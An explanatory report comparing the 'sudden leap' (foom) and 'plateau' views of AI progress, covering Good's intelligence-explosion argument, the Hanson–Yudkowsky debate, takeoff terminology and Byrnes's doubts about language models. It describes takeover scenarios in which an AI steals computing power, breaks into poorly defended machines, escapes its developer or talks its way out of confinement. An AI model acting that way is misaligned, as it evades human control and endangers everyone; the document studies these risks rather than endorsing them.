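# Sudden leap to a godlike AI, or a plateau near human level: the arguments and the evidence

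## What the two scenarios claim

Researchers and company leaders who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match human ability disagree about what happens after that. In one scenario, a small team builds a system that looks unimpressive at first. Within days or weeks, perhaps months, it improves itself so far beyond its makers' abilities that nobody can stop it. The rest of the world still looks much like today's and has not prepared. In the other scenario, models from several companies match human experts or modestly surpass them. Each release improves somewhat on the last, and no company leads for long. Hospitals and engineering firms spend years working the models into what they do.

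The sudden version goes back mainly to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it "foom". In late 2008 he debated it online with the economist Robin Hanson, and they later collected the exchange as a book. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) still defends something close to it. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, reports that most others in the field now rank the scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the latter view in an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He pointed out that the leading models had similar test scores, that companies kept leapfrogging one another, and that models were specialising, whereas the theory had led people to expect a single all-knowing model.

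Sacks called what had failed to arrive a "godlike superintelligence", and "god AI" has since become a common label for the end point of the sudden scenario. Some people use the label to warn of that outcome and others to dismiss it. The investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times in April 2023 of a "God-like AI" beyond human control or understanding (Longreads, 2023). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a god AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He said a god AI would understand human language, genomes, proteins and physics all "supremely well" (Insider Gaming, *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry*). That description covers breadth of mastery but not self-improvement or escape. Huang also guessed that a god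 AI would exist someday, on "biblical scales" of time (PC Gamer).

Yudkowsky uses drier terms than "godlike". The subtitle of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) includes "superhuman AI", and the book's publicity uses the term "artificial superintelligence".

### Good's argument

Both camps are arguing about a piece of reasoning from the 1960s. Its author, I. J. Good, was a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

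1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and so better machines than itself, if people designed it.
4. The better machine could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

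The inference from human designers to "better than itself" is the philosopher David Chalmers's explanation of Good's argument, which Good states more briefly. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before 2000.

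The four steps imply that machine intelligence will keep rising, but not how far or how fast. Suppose the first machine-designed machine is 10 points better than its designer on some scale of intelligence, the next gains 5 points, and the next 2.5. Every generation improves on the one before, as Good requires, yet none is ever more than 20 points above the start. With other numbers, growth has no such limit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines machines that need two years of their own thinking time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many of them fit into four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules out the infinity, though it may still allow intelligence far above the human level. The dispute is therefore about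 whether each gain in AI research helps enough to keep later gains from shrinking, which Good's argument assumes.

Chalmers also split the argument into premises that a critic can accept or reject one at a time. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "soon" Chalmers means within decades, though he allows that years would not be unreasonable for the last step. All three premises make an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such AI. They also assume that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which some critics deny. People who hold the gradual view usually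 accept the first premise, and many accept the second. They reject the step to AI++ or expect it much later.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, though writers differ on how capable it must be. For Byrnes, AGI would be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, and nothing in mid-2025 came near that. Yudkowsky and Soares are less strict about the term. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they answered in August 2025 that "You could call it that if you'd like", but guessed that GPT-5, then new, reasoned less generally than a child. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google use a scale instead of a single threshold. As ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?*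 describes it, the scale has six levels, from no AI to superhuman, and separately distinguishes narrow from general systems, so a chess program can be at the top level and still be narrow.

The terms "weak" and "strong" superintelligence can mislead, because this report uses them differently from some earlier writers. In 1993 Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind of human quality that runs very fast. He doubted that speed alone would produce much insight, since a dog's mind would not arrive at human ideas even after a thousand years of dog life. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) drew the same distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, but conceded that it might not be clear-cut. That distinction concerns how a mind differs from a human one. The two scenarios disagree about what a mind could do to the world, so this report defines the terms by that instead. *Weak superintelligence*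 here means AI somewhat better than the best humans at most intellectual work, but still dependent on human institutions, experiments and supply chains. *Strong superintelligence* means AI so far beyond humans that no human effort could match or check it, which is what "god AI" usually means. The two usages can conflict. Vinge thought a merely fast mind, running a million times quicker than its keepers, would talk its way out of confinement within a few years of its own time. Such a mind would be weak in Vinge's sense but perhaps not in the sense used here.

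Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then more capable of doing that research.

Many systems improve without being recursive in this sense, and Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a notation that shows the difference. Let *X* be whatever part of the system is changing, *Φ* the feedback on how well it works, and *I* the improver, the mechanism that proposes and selects changes. One round of improvement is then

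*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ ; *Φ*ₖ).

If the improver *I* stays fixed while *X* gets better at a task such as repairing software, the result is ordinary improvement, however many rounds it runs. The process becomes recursive when *I* also improves, so that round 50 has a better improver than round 1. Liu and colleagues stress that a series of improving agents does not establish recursion, because one unchanging procedure may have produced them all. An AI company whose models write most of its code has completed part of Good's third step. Whether the fourth step follows depends on what the models contribute to *I*.

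### How developers make a language model

Yudkowsky developed his case for a sudden leap before large language models (LLMs) existed, and much of the present disagreement is about whether LLMs could make such a leap. Developers build an LLM in stages, starting with pretraining. They run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The network learns grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

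Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries a task many times, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits training on checkable answers with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but doubts that the gains extend to everything a model would need to improve itself. Developers then give the finished model tools, memory and instructions, which Liu and colleagues call a harness, so that it can work through long tasks as an agent. A better harness can make an agent more capable without new training.

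The size of a training run is measured by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Compute alone understates progress, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Byrnes cites a well-known 2020 paper on scaling in which two neural network designs reach different levels of accuracy with the same compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as many operations to train its next model, and its new methods need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute grows thirtyfold. The distinction matters because AI systems that do AI research could improve algorithms without waiting for new chips. An intelligence explosion driven entirely by better algorithms, with a fixed stock of chips, would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

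### Four questions that often arrive as one

The limits of AI's abilities may differ from field to field. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, accepts that AI may help to win battles and elections but argues that "God-like capabilities" in such matters are far-fetched, because large social systems are too complex for anyone to predict and control perfectly. Someone who holds that view could still expect machines to surpass every living mathematician.

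How long AI takes to reach superintelligence depends on where one starts and stops measuring. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists several points that Bostrom marks along the way: human level; a "crossover", after which most of the improvement comes from the AI itself; a single system as capable as all of human civilisation; and strong superintelligence. Two forecasters who both say "two years" may be measuring between different points.

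Speed is also easy to confuse with smoothness. A quantity that doubles every month grows enormously within a year without ever jumping. The entry on intelligence explosions at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, separates "hard" from "soft" takeoff by speed alone. Yet plenty of people who call their view "slow takeoff" expect the takeoff to last a few years at most. They use "slow" to mean continuous, with weaker versions of each dangerous ability appearing before the strong one. The distinction matters because a continuous takeoff gives some warning even when it is fast.

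Another question is whether one system would get far ahead of all the others. Good (1962) considered this and thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good also remarked that if machines communicate closely enough, whether they count as one or several becomes a matter of definition. This point is still relevant because a company can now run many copies of one model at once.

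Sacks's post conflates the four questions. Developers had similar scores and often overtook one another, which is good evidence that none had a runaway lead in August 2025. It is much weaker evidence about how capable AI will become, because several companies could reach strong superintelligence within weeks of one another. It is also weak evidence against a later acceleration. In Good's argument, the explosion begins once machines are better than people at designing machines, and until then rivals should be about as close as they were.

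### Three things people mean by a plateau

The word "plateau" is also ambiguous. It can mean that AI of every kind stops improving, or nearly stops, around the human level. Vinge described an early version of this in 1993, as the sign that the singularity was not going to happen. In that case, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. People would own very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up", and would probably remember the period as a golden age.

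Others use "plateau" to mean steady progress with no levelling off. They expect AI to keep improving at about its present rate even after it takes over the research, perhaps because experiments and chip factories will still take as long as they do now. A steady pace rules out an explosion, but it could still lead to strong superintelligence after enough decades.

The last meaning is a limit specific to LLMs, which a different method could pass. In a 2023 post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes adopted the label "LLM plateau-ist" for this belief, but added a note in June 2026 regretting the label. Byrnes pointed out there that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. Byrnes had meant that LLMs may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that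 are necessary for transforming the world. On an exam that was half chess problems and half sports trivia, a chess engine would stay at 50% however strong its chess became.

Each meaning would show up differently in the evidence. If there is a ceiling, scores would flatten on hard tests of every kind, whatever method developers try. If progress is steady, scores would keep rising at the same rate even as AI takes over more of the research. If the limit is specific to LLMs, they would make fast progress on some kinds of task and very little on others, which a chart of average scores could hide.

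Four positions cover most of the debate. The entries give the typical view, and holders of the same position differ among themselves.

| Position | How high? | How fast, from about human level? | How smoothly? | One system far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap | Strong superintelligence | Days to months | A jump | Yes |
| Leap from a different kind of AI | Strong superintelligence; LLMs fall short of it | Very fast, once someone finds the new method | A jump | Probably |
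| Fast, continuous takeoff from today's methods | Strong superintelligence | Months to a few years | Steep but continuous | Possibly; rivals start close behind |
| Plateau or slow climb | Near human level, or weak superintelligence for a long time | Years to decades, if at all | Gradual | No |

People in the second row agree with many people in the fourth about LLMs and with those in the first about takeoff. Byrnes also reads Yudkowsky as only moderately confident that the dangerous system will be an LLM. So if LLMs stalled, the case for a continuous takeoff from today's methods would be weakened most, and the case for a sudden leap would be about as strong as it was before LLMs existed.

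## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden leap

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected rapid change when they debated in 2008. Hanson thought an economy run by machine minds might double in size every month, or at the slowest every year, compared with about every fifteen years today. They disagreed mostly about where the growth would happen. Hanson pictured it spread across many firms that trade and copy one another's ideas, while Yudkowsky expected even faster growth, most of it inside a single project. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson added another post in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

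The fullest version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A company, university or government builds an AI that begins to improve itself and does not level off. The AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals more computers. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within seventy-two hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machines, and from then on events depend mainly on what the AI wants. Yudkowsky lists what this scenario takes for granted:

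1. The AI makes large gains, not small ones, by doing better computer science than its makers.
2. It makes them with computers that it already has or can get quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into physical power, starting from existing human technology.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 partly tested Yudkowsky's protein example in 2020, when it predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. This did not lead to molecular machines, but Yudkowsky had allowed for some cleverer route, so the result does not rule out his scenario. However, he had chosen this skill as a marker of great power, and a system with no other skills achieved it without general intelligence and gained little power from it alone.

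### Why self-improvement would differ from past progress

Yudkowsky's argument centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much better an AI gets at thinking when it works on making its own mind larger, faster or better designed. People have always had weaker feedback loops of this sort. Farming fed more inventors, and computers help engineers design computers. But nobody could use these gains to give themselves a bigger brain or faster neurons. On this view, all recorded progress comes from brains of a fixed design working with a growing stock of knowledge.

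An AI that redesigns itself changes the designer too. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate, compares the two cases to owning a bond. If the owner spends the interest, *m* a year, then the total received after *t* years is

*y* = *mt*.

If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, those earn interest as well, and

*dy*/*dt* = *my*, which gives *y* = eᵐᵗ.

Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either peter out or "go FOOM", because a gentle climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

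A reader objected beneath the post, correctly, that the equation offers no such choice, since *m* can take any value. A reinvested sum grows exponentially at either 3% a year or 3% a day, but it doubles in about 23 years at the first rate and 23 days at the second. Answering someone else, Yudkowsky argued that human speed is a small target. An astronomer can say that an asteroid will probably miss a small region of space without predicting its path, and in the same way, he argued, an AI's growth will probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. The best reply, I think, came from another commenter, who pointed out that AI starts on the human timescale because people do the early work of improving it. When AI takes over the research, progress therefore starts at the rate human teams had just reached, rather than at a random one, and a leap needs something that raises that rate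 steeply.

Hanson distrusted this style of reasoning. He wanted to use ideas that had already worked on familiar cases, and he looked for guidance to the few times growth had sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky answered with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data can break when the behaviour behind it changes. He also complained that everyone picks different precedents. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power, and an online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Still, Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions, so his case also relies heavily on history.

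### The chain-reaction comparison

Yudkowsky illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones, and the reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down.

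That slow pace depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. So the delay before each gain takes effect matters as much as the size of the gain.

For AI, a *k* below 1 produces what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. This would happen if each further gain required exponentially more thought, so that *w* units of thought produced an improvement of log(*w*). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the figure to 6.915, and later rounds hardly change it. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. A leap requires *k* well above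 1 and a short delay. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the pile is not evidence of the value of *k* for AI.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite its code before building chip factories because the gains from faster improvements can be reinvested sooner. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested all year, comes to more than 6,000-fold, which far exceeds a single hundredfold return at the end of the year. Today's developers can change an agent's harness in an afternoon, while pretraining a large model takes weeks or months.

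Laboratory experiments add a delay that faster thinking may not shorten. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, starts from Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that an AI past the critical point reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk then lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe. One is that the AI already has the knowledge it needs or can acquire it quickly, and a simple model tests that condition. A share *r* of the available hypotheses is worth testing. An agent of intelligence β picks the best with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of running a useful test is

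π = β + (1 − β)*r*.

An agent with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however rare good hypotheses are. In simulations of physical research, where each test took 100 times as long as in digital research, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in digital research.

The ceiling follows from the model's definition of intelligence, under which a smarter agent chooses better tests but can never design a faster one. Yudkowsky thought smarter scientists might also get more out of data they already had, though he granted that particle physics seemed to need accelerators more than ideas. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. AI research is mostly digital, so the argument is a bigger problem for the molecular machines than for the self-improvement.

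### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns are large. Natural selection is inefficient because it cannot plan and has to work through random mutation. Yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains did not have to grow a hundredfold either, as ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argues that if such an inefficient process made steady gains over five million years, minds that keep getting better at redesigning themselves should improve at an accelerating rate.

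Most of the difference between people and chimpanzees probably lies in how the brain works, not in its size, so the growth of the brain does not show how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain adds. When Yudkowsky introduced the 2013 report on a forum, he drew a conclusion from that growth about *fitness*, meaning success at leaving offspring. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, selection should have shrunk the brain and freed the energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have increased fitness by more than the extra energy use reduced it. Economists call this pattern, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total use, the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may end up spending more on it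 in total.

*Hard Takeoff* also suggests, more tentatively, that general intelligence may have a threshold, like a machine that does little until its last gear is in place and then gains many abilities at once. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but their abilities differ greatly. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, since the two lines had diverged long enough ago for many separate changes to add up.

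Another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is language. Humans are far more numerous and much better at passing on what they learn, so their knowledge accumulates over generations. If this accounts for most of the gap, our ancestors crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once, and we should not expect an AI with a somewhat better mind than ours to make a similar gain.

Yudkowsky gives several replies to the objection. He argues that culture needs a brain that can use it, and that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one head to another would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that people may be barely over the communication threshold, since they cannot copy skills directly and AIs might. A critic can answer that the first 1% of sharing may have mattered more than the other 99%. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press, which only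 improved the sharing of knowledge, seems to have brought greater gains than writing did, which would be odd if the critic were right. Finally, he doubts that so young a species has already passed every important threshold.

Most of this does not answer the objection. Human power has grown enormously over the last ten thousand years with brains of much the same design, as Yudkowsky's own account of past progress assumes. An industrial country therefore differs from a band of hunter-gatherers mostly in knowledge, tools and population. Biology helps to explain why humans could start accumulating these things, but it is much weaker evidence of what a further improvement in brains would add, because nobody has observed one. Yudkowsky himself raises two other problems that weaken the fossil evidence. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, so brains may have improved at a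 steady pace even as further improvements became harder. And intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, which may make its evolution look easier than it was.

The narrower conclusion that does hold up is that human-level intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware than ape-level intelligence, and that there is no known reason for improvement to become much harder just above the human level. People struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the human mind's design is not near its limit.

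LLMs don't fit this comparison well, because they train on the written record and so start with much of what human culture took millennia to accumulate. A further leap would have to come from something else, such as better reasoning or thousands of copies sharing what they learn.

### Spare computers and new insight

Yudkowsky thought that, besides improving itself, a slow-growing AI might suddenly acquire far more computing power. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors has planned changes to itself that will take fifty years. It then rents a huge number of computers, or breaks into poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will run on all the new machines. In the reactor analogy, adding uranium can push a pile past the critical point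 even though each brick works as before.

Insight could produce another jump. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own code. One reader pointed out that this might give people years or decades of warning, since an AI would have to become very capable first.

Yudkowsky also believed that better minds matter more than additional minds, since nobody would replace a human researcher with four chimpanzees. Hanson's forecasts of an economy of machine minds assumed that those minds would be software copies of scanned human brains. Yudkowsky complained that the forecasts left out brains that were faster, larger or better designed. Hanson replied that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

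### Hanson's case against a lone winner

In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to ask what a single project would need to overtake everyone else. UberTool develops tools that improve one another, keeps the best ones secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this would work. He wrote that tools often improve one another, but these bursts of improvement usually run out, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

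Hanson also cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools, which would help build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If such a loop could carry a small group past the rest of the world, this group should have had a good chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine and the railway, where different people built on one another's work over decades.

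Yudkowsky replied that human brains did take over the world, and that Engelbart failed because his feedback loop was too weak. He argued that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. A computer mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't improve the engineer's brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky then discussed what makes a winner's lead large or small. Hanson argued that leads shrink when rivals can see what works and copy it, when firms need one another's products, and when everyone uses the same standards. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added that, although many people can use a good idea at once, an AI that seizes the internet's weakly defended computers may be able to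 keep other AIs out of them.

The close race that David Sacks described in 2025 favours Hanson's view on copying, although no model had yet reached the stage at which Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead. In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

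### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that a simple design from one team had passed centuries of human Go knowledge in days, without slowing down near the human level or acquiring thousands of small insights from others.

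Hanson was not persuaded, because Go is one narrow task, and large gains on such a task are compatible with slow progress across the broad range of tools that general ability would need.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each had a point. AlphaGo Zero showed that progress need not stop at the human level. But its training method stayed the same throughout, so it was not recursive self-improvement, and Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Open-source projects also reproduced the method within about a year, which is consistent with Hanson's remarks about copying.

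### The case since language models

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies less on a sudden leap than the 2008 posts did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. That claim doesn't depend on how quickly the system arrives. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers over months, well before it becomes a strong superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already allowed for a slower timetable in 2013, when he wrote that the period between the start of the explosion and superintelligence might last "months or years", or only days or seconds.

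Speed still affects how convincing the case is. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers can learn from the misbehavior of weaker versions, and governments have time to step in. After a sudden jump, people may not survive the first serious failure. Someone who rejects the sudden jump can still accept the book's conclusion, but must believe that people will fail to act on the warnings, or that lessons from weaker systems will not apply to stronger ones.

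In 2021, while arguing with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky described the generality of LLMs as shallow, and GPT-5 had not much changed his mind by August 2025. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

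Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Yudkowsky's response. The methods, he wrote, should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same process may get there. (Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so 15% is closer to 90% than it sounds.)

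Yudkowsky concedes a good deal to LLMs here. He wrote that before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky was one of them, as Snider (2026) notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. Yudkowsky now thinks that this line of development may lead to an extinction-level threat in the "unpredictably immediate future". This view allows for a sharp jump, but it does not commit him to one that takes weeks, or to a single winner.

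The proof seemed sudden to forecasters, who a week earlier had expected a solution around 2035. It seems gradual in Alpöge's timeline, which, as Mowshowitz describes it, has a series of advances between 6 October and 16 November, beginning with a result from OpenAI, a rival company. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude pulled ahead near the end.

Snider agrees that similar leaps may soon come in AI research but finds the order of events encouraging. Superhuman research arrived before AI could act independently across the wider world, and without what some researchers call a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities spread to new fields but its good behaviour does not. If a single threshold brought many abilities at once, superhuman research and independent action should have arrived closer together. One commenter reasonably wondered how such research differs from independent action, apart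 from the lack of robots. Another thought an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be an excellent assistant for starting self-improvement, in which case the gap might not last.

LLMs do not work much like the AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, which would read and rewrite its own source code. A reader called luzr objected at the time that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections that the AI might not be able to understand. This description fits LLMs rather well. Someone else replied that an AI able to write a better AI has no need to edit itself, and companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. But each successor has to be trained, which brings back some of the delay that self-editing would have avoided.

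Hardware also turned out to matter more than he expected. In 2013 he thought AI would be "mostly about algorithms", though he acknowledged that a large organisation might use huge amounts of computing power from the start. In that case, he suggested, there would be more to gain from improving wasteful algorithms.

His most testable prediction from that year is that an AI trying to improve itself without outside help should either stall or break through. Yudkowsky thought the band between those outcomes, where the AI makes slow but significant progress, "need not be wide". Present models still work with human researchers, so they do not test the prediction cleanly. If AI systems took over the research and then improved at a steady, moderate pace for years, that result would be hard to reconcile with his theory.

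A stall in LLMs would be much less of a problem for Yudkowsky. In a comment on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a reader defends a podcast remark of Yudkowsky's, arguing that people who have only recently heard of AI often do not realise that LLMs are just one kind.

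## The view that language models stall and a different kind of AI takes off

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never become superintelligent, no matter how much data, reinforcement learning or supporting software they get. He expects someone to eventually find a different method that learns more like the human brain. He guesses that this method will go from seeming irrelevant to strong superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within a week. By then, he expects LLMs to be better and cheaper, and people to take them for granted. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he did not rule out a shorter or longer wait.

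Unlike Yudkowsky's, this foom does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated AI researchers will increase optimization power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right method, so an ordinary number of human researchers could do the remaining work. He argues that an AI that does excellent AI research will already be excellent at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short takeoff.

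### The brain as proof that a better learner exists

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes reads the cortex as a single learning algorithm that is much the same throughout and starts out knowing nothing. The design has to be fairly compact, because humans have only about 25,000 genes and those must also describe the rest of the body. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

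Nobody knows how the cortex produces human reasoning and invention. There are dozens of theories, but Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete one could write a program that reasons and invents as people do, and the existing simulations are only toy models. He concludes that at least one important idea about learning is still missing.

The brain shows that a compact learner can need far less data than an LLM, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs lack the essential part. One reader replied that the cortex seems to do roughly what an LLM's network does, which is to build a predictive model of the world, and that LLMs instead lack anything like the older brain regions underneath. Another cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. If they are right, developers could add the missing parts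 to an LLM, and progress would continue from the level LLMs had already reached. Byrnes thinks that developers already know about the other parts and use them where they help, and that the cortex is the part they don't have.

### What Byrnes thinks language models cannot do

Byrnes has never published a full case against LLMs, and in mid-2026 he said he did not plan to. The nearest thing is a narrower argument about continual learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes continual learning from keeping track of new facts. A person who spends twenty years in a field ends up thinking in ways that no set of notes could have given them at fifteen. An LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it picks up during a task has to fit into its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

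Byrnes predicts that an LLM trained on text without any linear algebra could not extend the subject, even with several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. An LLM writes one fragment of text at a time, passing the context through a fixed number of layers for each fragment. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. If the subject needs more such steps than the layers allow, the model cannot understand the textbook. Writing notes for itself would not help, because it would have to read them with the same frozen parameters. A student could learn the subject from the same books in weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read.

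A commenter beneath the post disputed the point about notes, arguing that when a model writes text and reads it back, the results of its last layers reach its first ones. A model that thinks at length can therefore take far more steps than it has layers. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that its early layers can easily use, and that AI research may not need a new subject as deep as linear algebra, because a trained model has already learned the field's main ideas. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is just another textbook. Nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are relying on intuition about what the layers can do.

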